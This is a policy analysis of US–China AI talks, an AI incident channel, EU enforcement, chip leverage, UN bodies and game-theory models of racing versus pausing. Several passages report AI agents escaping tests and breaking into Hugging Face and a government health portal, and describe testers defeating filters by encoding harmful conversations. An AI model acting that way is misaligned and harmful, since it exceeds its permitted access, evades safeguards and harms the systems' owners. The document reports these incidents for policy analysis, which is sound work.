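It's also hard to distinguish what China wants from what it is able to do. A country that can't get enough advanced chips to lead at the frontier would emphasise adoption whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence. If Chinese chips improved enough, those leaders might start to race. They might also change their minds if they came to believe Trump, who repeated in November that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

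Present evidence suggests that the Chinese state's policy is to get AI widely adopted, though some Chinese companies aim to build superintelligence. That should make Beijing easier to bargain with than a rival whose overriding goal was to build superintelligence first. But the state hasn't stopped those companies, and an American government can't assume that it will.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

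Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to create a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May and September summits together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, but the agreement's published terms date from September.

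Officials held the first AI dialogue in this series that month as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. American and Chinese officials had met on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, but never held a second round of those talks.

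Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight results. The two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so the officials who run it also bargain over tariffs and farm exports. This gives it powerful sponsors and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

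On 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, and China threatened countermeasures.

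Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

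| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An "AI Dialogue" |
| Incidents | A channel for direct alerts about serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Military use | A human involved in every major operation | AI under human control, with no specific military limit |
| Guardrails | "Minimum" ones, not defined | Cooperation to guard against safety risks |
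| Limits on training or capability | None announced | None announced |

The military understanding is the least certain item in the table. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes that Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers many more operations, so it would be a real advance if Beijing confirmed it. The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day they and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a declaration stating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

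UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, again under the trade talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen they promised an action plan for stable relations but did not specify its contents or timetable, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*. The incident channel still lacks basic rules, and agreeing on them in Miami would be a modest but useful result.

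### How would the incident channel work?

The two governments haven't published a threshold for sending a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

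The Hugging Face breach would probably have required a warning under Triolo's test, because hundreds of agents broke into an American company, but it would not have under Chan's, because they did little damage. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. That case would be even harder to judge, because the system belonged to a foreign government, but not to either of the two countries that share the channel.

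Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has an interest in reporting its own accident quickly, before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but it will not give notice of an attack it has ordered. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

Nobody has said publicly who would send the warnings or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks each side would need technical staff, in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, is an obvious American candidate. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions,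 so Chinese officials may hesitate to tell it about their companies' failures.

A channel also works only if officials are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A warning about a fast-moving cyberattack would be of little use if officials first had to decide whether to talk to each other.

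Triolo says that before the United States and China could warn each other of serious AI incidents, both would have to require their major AI companies to report them. America leaves this to the states. California gives companies 15 days to report, and the reports go to the state's emergency office rather than to Washington, so an American warning could reach Beijing two weeks late even if every company obeyed the law.

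Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But this duty falls mainly on the operator of the damaged network, whereas the channel needs reports from the developer whose model did the damage.

Even a developer that wants to report an incident may not know that it has one to report. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, an American official could have told Beijing only that someone had attacked Hugging Face. A useful channel would have to let officials send incomplete warnings like this one and correct them later.

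A warning can also reveal secrets. If an official explains how a model escaped, the other side learns what the model can do and which defences failed. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

### Graded responses, and duties before release

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has suggested that the two countries get around the dispute over thresholds by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses, rather than on one fixed red line. His institute is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

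The United States and China need shared terms. The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's list of the September results refers to AI throughout. Trump applies his term to all AI, so a warning about an "SI incident" could concern a faulty chatbot or a machine that nobody can control.

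With graded responses, the two governments could handle a small failure without treating it as a crisis. A contained escape might require only a note between technical staff, an attack on a company might require both sides to share logs, and a threat to nuclear systems might require a call between presidents. A single red line is hard to place because AI improves gradually. If the line is too low, the governments will soon ignore it, and if it is too high, they may cross it before they notice.

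The drawback of grades is that a government embarrassed by an incident could argue for a lower one. Grades also don't oblige anyone to stop unless stopping is one of the required responses. The two ideas could be combined by making the highest grade require a halt to the model involved. Without that requirement, Liu's proposal would improve how accidents are managed but do little to prevent the most dangerous models.

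The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should move from accidents to prevention, and next take up what developers must do before they release a system. China already assesses AI services offered to the public, mainly for their content, and America has its voluntary review of the strongest models. Adding a common minimum test for hacking or biological weapons would require only a modest change to either arrangement. The test would still miss models that a company uses only internally.

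### Would slowing down give China the lead?

The usual American objection to a slowdown is that China would take the lead. That risk depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If Amodei is right about the size of America's lead, a pause of a few months would shrink it but not end it, while a pause of a year or more would probably put China ahead.

A short pause by American developers wouldn't slow Chinese developers at first, even if the Chinese developers mostly follow American ones. Some people argue that they would have to slow down too, but a follower nine months behind would still have nine months of American results to learn from. After closing the gap, it would find it harder to move ahead because it would have nobody left to follow.

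Bessent's own remark that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" weakens the objection. If he is right, and the November rules do stop Chinese companies from renting better chips, a short pause would put America's lead at less risk than its officials suggest. If he is wrong, the controls aren't protecting that lead as well as he thinks, with or without a pause.

The opposite argument is that export controls make China less willing to slow down. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while America keeps its technological advantage. From Beijing's point of view, a joint limit on those terms could fix China in second place. Amodei's plan has the same problem because it keeps the chip controls.

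The events of November support only part of this argument. Three days after the US tightened its rules, Xi still received Trump warmly and promised closer cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop the escalating controls and sees Trump as its best hope. So the controls may even have encouraged Beijing to talk. But China gives up almost nothing by talking. Accepting a limit on its best models would be a major sacrifice, and nobody has tested whether it would do so while the controls remain.

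China also made no public offer to slow AI development when Trump allowed sales of H200 chips, and it ordered few of them. But Washington had asked for a share of the revenue, not a limit on training, so this didn't show whether China would accept a limit in exchange for chips. To find out, America could offer to relax some export controls in return for a training limit that it could verify and would also obey.

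The American and Chinese governments have agreed to manage crises by discussing dangers and trying to warn each other when something goes wrong. Neither has promised joint restraint, which would require each to stop its own companies from doing something they want to do. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he wouldn't allow strong regulations that suppress superintelligence. Beijing has the power to restrain its developers but little reason to use it while American developers keep going.

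## What can other states and international bodies do?

Other governments can cut off frontier developers' access to customers or chips, but none can order an American or Chinese company to stop training a model. The governments that could withhold the most tend to depend on the United States for defence, and they have rarely withheld anything important without American approval.

### Access to the European market

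The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on the companies that provide the most advanced ones. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and have outside experts test their models. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how its AI Office can escalate a case:

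1. It can demand documents and answers from a company.
2. If the answers aren't good enough, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can order the company to correct what is wrong.
4. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission can also fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 per cent is about $2 billion, roughly what the company owes for ten days of compute. A fine imposed now would be smaller, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover. Losing access to the EU's market of about 450 million people would probably hurt developers more than a fine.

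So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

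On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of investigations as a possible next step, although some news outlets have called the questions themselves an investigation.

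Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Even so, the EU has a legal right to information that the US government still mostly relies on developers to volunteer. Paul Triolo says a US–China incident channel would work only if the major developers had to report, as they already must under EU law.

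The Act is weaker on models that a company hasn't released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A European Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this reading, and even if it is right, the Commission would gain authority only after developers had lost control. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear about a model early, but companies don't have to ask permission.

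The Commission is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, about one for each company that received the questions on training data, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models so that it can rely less on what companies choose to tell it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

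A better-staffed Commission still couldn't stop a training run in California. A developer that disliked its demands could leave the European market and keep training. Meta did this on a small scale in 2024, when it withheld some new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, and the US government might retaliate against the EU. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation within hours. The Commission still fined Google another €890 million in July 2026, so it can withstand some American pressure, but banning a leading American model would bring much more.

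### The chip supply chain

Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make things that frontier developers won't soon be able to buy enough of elsewhere. The timings in this table are rough estimates based on how the industry works.

| | What its companies supply | When a refusal would hurt | Why refusal is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and have no competitor, plus their spare parts and servicing | A year or more for new factories; sooner if ASML also stopped servicing existing machines | The machines contain American technology, and China can retaliate too |
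| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacture of nearly all the most advanced AI chips | Within months | Taiwan needs American weapons and support against China |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy | Within months, once stocks ran out | American troops help to defend the country, and its chip companies run factories in China |

The Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports several times, but against China and mostly at American urging. It has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines there. In 2023, after talks with Washington, it also began to require licences for some less advanced machines. ASML lost sales as a result, but China still accounted for more than a third of its revenue in 2024 because many older machines could still be exported legally.

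The Dutch would find it much harder to refuse American customers, or the Taiwanese factories that serve them. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and the US government claims authority under its export law over many foreign products that use American technology. If the Dutch government withheld machines to slow American AI, the US government could respond by cutting off the parts ASML needs to build them. The Netherlands also relies on NATO, and therefore on the United States, for its security.

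China can punish the Dutch as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The dispute shows how quickly a small state can face shortages after intervening in the chip trade, although it did not involve frontier AI.

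Taiwan has even less freedom to act against the United States. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 because new American rules left it little choice. When Taiwan tried to use chips for a purpose of its own in September 2025, it announced export restrictions on South Africa, a much weaker country that had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended the restrictions two days later. Taiwan buys most of its major weapons from the United States, which has no treaty obligation to defend it, so no Taiwanese government is likely to cut off American developers while it fears a Chinese invasion. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will make any threat to withhold chips weaker over time.

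South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung sold roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in mid-2025. The American company Micron sold most of the rest, so American developers would have a partial substitute if South Korea restricted supply. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and the two Korean companies need American permission to bring advanced equipment into their Chinese factories. The South Korean government also wants more AI, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and South Korean companies.

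All three have already helped the United States deny China the best chips and tools. They could still tighten controls on older machines and on servicing, but they have already used much of their leverage over Beijing. Most of their remaining leverage is over American developers, and using it would mean confronting the United States, which they rely on for protection. Such pressure would also take time to work, because developers could keep training on the chips they already have.

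### Britain's expertise

Britain's government has less to withhold, but it knows more about frontier models than most other governments. It founded the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, and leading developers were letting it test some models before release. It is much larger than the European Commission's evaluation unit, though it lacks the Commission's legal powers.

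Developers have changed their safeguards in response to the institute's findings. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that testers from the British institute and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of dangerous requests. The testers had encoded harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to engineering fixes.

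Both accounts show that a government with skilled testers can make a model safer without a law. They come from the companies, though, and Anthropic also credits the American testers, so it's unclear what the British institute achieved alone. But in both cases the company could fix the problem and continue with its plans. There is no comparable public example of the institute persuading a developer to abandon a training run.

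The institute can't demand access to a model, delay its release or punish a company that ignores a finding. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers hadn't given the institute access to models before release, although they had promised to do so the previous November. Access improved that year, but developers can still refuse it. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament hasn't passed any.

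Parliament has an unusual opportunity to regulate AI research because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google could move some of the research done there abroad. Britain and the EU would also gain from working together, because Britain has experienced testers and the EU can compel developers to cooperate. British experience would make the European Commission's testers harder to mislead.

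### What international bodies can decide

Some international bodies assess the evidence on AI, and others bring governments together to discuss it. Only the Security Council could make rules that bind every member of the United Nations.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Its 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks each year | Recommend particular policies or study military uses |
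| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and others discuss policy at annual meetings, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Adopt binding rules; the co-chairs only summarise the discussion |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts nominated by about 30 countries and several organisations assess what AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Recommend specific policies or compel companies to share data |
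| UN Security Council | Order every UN member to act, including through sanctions | Pass a resolution that any of its five permanent members vetoes |

The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. They matter most to countries with no frontier developer or testing institute, which would otherwise depend on what the companies and the two leading powers told them. Shared evidence can also help governments agree on a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention on climate change two years later. But global emissions kept rising, because the assessments didn't remove the reasons to burn fossil fuels.

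The United States may not accept the evidence of the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The same month, the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the expert group that advises the Commission. His reputation helps all three, but he has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss their findings as advocacy.

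On 23 September 2026 the Security Council heard from Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Altman said the most important decisions couldn't be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Bengio denied that companies are trapped in a race and called the race "the product of choices" they had made, Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported.

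Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted states to develop ways to verify each other's commitments, set common standards for testing models and notify each other of serious incidents (Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*). Delangue was less worried about powerful AI itself than about a few companies and countries controlling it. He defended open-source models and warned against basing decisions on fear, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*.

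The meeting produced warnings and proposals but no reported resolution. Council members disagreed about how to respond. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Later that week, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles one of Amodei's proposals. But they had been discussing it before the Council met, so the briefing probably contributed little to the agreement.

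Because of the veto, the Council can discuss a limit on AI much more easily than it can impose one. A resolution needs nine of its 15 members to vote for it, and none of the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to vote against. The veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions such as holding a meeting. France could therefore bring the chief executives before the Council, but the United States could veto any resolution binding American developers. The Stimson Center observes that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. South Korea and the Netherlands have no permanent seat, and Taiwan isn't a member of the UN.

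The permanent members of the UN Security Council can still agree on rules that mainly restrict other people. In 2004 the Council unanimously required every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution against using AI to make biological weapons might pass because it wouldn't slow the permanent members' own companies, but for the same reason it would do nothing about the race between those countries.

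### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany, which have considerable economic influence but can't individually match the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they must act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He was talking about trade and security in general, but some researchers have made a similar argument about AI. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that a group of states renounce superintelligence and monitor one another. The group would then use trade restrictions and controls on AI inputs to press other states to join, until it was strong enough to influence the superpowers.

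Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial rules but can't force each other to adopt them. A board with similar powers could help governments agree on tests and share warnings, but it couldn't force anyone to stop developing AI.

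The best argument for a coalition is that the United States would find it much harder to punish the members together than separately. It could threaten the Netherlands over ASML with fairly little harm to itself, but threatening the whole EU, Japan and South Korea at once would hurt it much more, because American developers need their machines, memory, materials and customers. These countries also have a strong reason to act, since an AI that escaped human control would endanger their citizens even though they had no part in building it.

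A coalition could be useful without defeating the United States, by offering American politicians who want restraint a ready-made agreement and an assurance that allies wouldn't exploit the delay. The European Commission hopes to do something like this with the new Congress. According to Uuk, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time.

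Neither superpower has to listen to other states, and events in 2026 suggest that the United States may not. France, which chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies that year, asked the other members to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six and asked to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. An American official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France could publish only its own summary of the talks in October, and it planned to try again in December. If the United States won't join its closest allies in testing models, it is unlikely to stop training them at those allies' request.

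The middle powers don't all want the same thing. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's technology minister urged the EU on 1 December to initiate a global agreement, and that Hungary had earlier suggested placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. At the same meeting, Germany's digital minister said that Europe needed to catch up with the leaders in advanced AI. A government that still hopes to have its own frontier developer may support rules that slow the leaders, but it will be reluctant to accept a limit that keeps its own companies behind.

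The objection is decisive against a coalition that relies only on persuasion, at least while Trump is president. A coalition that refused to supply chips would be much harder to ignore, but it would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have the strongest reasons not to join. Without them, it would still have customers and votes but little control over compute.

### Which strategies could these actors start?

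These governments can help start cooperative development, and some already have. The EU has binding rules for developers, and Britain has shown how a government can test their models. A coalition could also agree on common standards before the United States or China joined, and these would apply to any company that wanted to sell to its members. The standards wouldn't stop an American or Chinese developer from using a more dangerous model internally, so slowing the race would still require both superpowers to take part.

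Other states do a great deal to sustain an American bid for strategic advantage, though they can't start one. American developers need Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, and American controls on China would be much weaker if the Dutch began selling China their best chipmaking machines. An ally that disliked the race could ask for safety conditions in return for its help. No ally has publicly made its chip exports conditional on safer AI development.

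A moratorium would have to begin with the United States and China, but it couldn't last long without other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to the paper, a halt by both superpowers, with no enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years before a developer in another country reached the frontier. The draft agreement is therefore meant to include nearly every country and to track chips as factories produce them, which would require the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

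In the draft, the United States and China would initially govern the agreement alone, and states with "specific leverage" over AI could join them later. Chip-producing states would have a good claim to join. They would also find it very hard to stay out because they depend on the United States. That dependence now keeps them from restraining American developers, but it would also give them a strong reason to obey a halt that Washington and Beijing both supported.

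## When is it in a state's own interest to stop?

The United States and China would each support a halt only if they expected to do better by stopping than by racing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when stopping is better, but only for highly simplified models of states.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

People who think the race is inevitable usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game invented in 1950 by two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon explain in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. On this view, America and China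 each do better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a blunt version from Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who expects no help should hunt a rabbit instead. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

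In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to stop must punish cheating heavily enough that neither side gains from it. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat if the other cooperates, so the agreement mainly has to give each side confidence that the other has stopped.

### A worked example

Take two equally capable states and some invented payoffs. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 100, and a 50 per cent chance of losing, which costs 60. A state that races alone wins unless catastrophe strikes. Any racing, by one state or both, carries a chance q of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. If both stop, each gets 0. A state's expected payoffs are:

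- both race: (1 − q) × (50 − 30) − 1,000q = 20 − 1,020q
- it races alone: (1 − q) × 100 − 1,000q = 100 − 1,100q
- it stops while its rival races: (1 − q) × (−60) − 1,000q = −60 − 940q

| | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 10 | −31 | −184 |
| It races alone | 89 | 45 | −120 |
| It stops while its rival races | −69 | −107 | −248 |

When q is below 20/1,020, or about 2 per cent, neither state wants an agreement, because both prefer mutual racing to mutual stopping. Above that, the payoff from mutual racing is below 0, but the payoff from racing alone stays positive until q reaches 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Between 2 and 9 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer mutual stopping to mutual racing but each gains by racing if the other stops. Above 9 per cent, they are in an assurance game, where each state does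 best to stop if the other stops.

A state whose rival is racing still does best to race too, however dangerous racing is. It already faces the risk of catastrophe, so stopping would only give up its chance of winning. Racing beats stopping in this case by 80 × (1 − q), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

The 9 per cent threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is, and not on how bad losing is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point against Ash, who thought an agreement would need a chance of catastrophe well above 50 per cent. He would be roughly right if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

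How bad it would be to lose does affect how far a state must trust its rival. At q = 20 per cent, stopping is better than racing by 120 if the rival also stops, but worse by 64 if the rival races. Stopping is therefore the better choice once the chance that the rival stops exceeds 64/(64 + 120), or about 35 per cent. At q = 10 per cent, just past the threshold, a state would need to be 88 per cent sure that its rival would stop.

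Stopping may be harder than this suggests, because the 

calculation assumes that a state runs the same risk racing alone as it does racing a rival. If much of the danger comes from haste, a state racing alone could take more care. If that halved its risk, it would be tempted to race alone until q reached about 18 per cent.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Abraham and colleagues study a milder choice. Their two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or faster, with less attention to risk, and one of them is certain to succeed. Their model therefore fits pacing better than a moratorium. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates, and c the cost that any acceleration imposes on both. The baseline pace is the best reply to itself when

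c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If first and second place are worth 100 and −60, as in the worked example, and x is 30 per cent, the gain is 0.2 × 160 = 32. Restraint is then stable only if acceleration adds at least 3.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. This threshold is easier to reach than 9 per cent because a country gives up less by keeping to the slower pace.

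Governments also choose more than once. Players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but AGI arrives only once, and the threat has no force afterwards. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and each country receives an income until it does. Suppose c is 20, so that a country that accelerates alone still gains 12. To remove the temptation to accelerate, a slower pace must earn about 1.3 more per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 12 more if the chance is 50 per cent.

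Recent evidence is discouraging on both counts. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement is starting, which would bring AGI closer. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, so speed seems to be rewarded even before AGI arrives. Root's RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives more reason for hope. It adds risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

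### "Are we Doomed to an AI Race?"

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two rival states. Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on five quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
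- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build, σ
- the chance that the winner's system is safe, s, which is 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race

The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

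Pausing is the best reply to a pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and the best reply even to a racing rival when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

Here B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal states P is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Pausing is the best reply to a pause | Pausing is the best reply even to racing |
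|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, an outcome called Preemption in the paper. Between the thresholds they play an assurance game, called Trust. Above the higher threshold is Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses whatever the other does. The worked example never reaches harmony because a state that stops alone in that example always loses, but in this model it keeps an 18 per cent chance of winning on the first row's figures.

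Unequal states can end up in a fourth world, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races. Using the figures in the first row and a leader that would win nine times in ten, this happens when C is between about 1 and 3.7. American officials fear this outcome. In the model, the follower is the state that needs to be persuaded to pause.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people come to see loss of control as more damaging. They didn't calculate this, since they never estimate the C that either government believes in. As evidence, they cite open letters, polls, President Biden's order on AI safety and the founding of AI safety institutes. That evidence is weak for the United States, because Trump had revoked Biden's order more than a year before the paper appeared. The Hugging Face breach happened two months after the paper appeared,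 and seems to have alarmed developers more than it alarmed the president.

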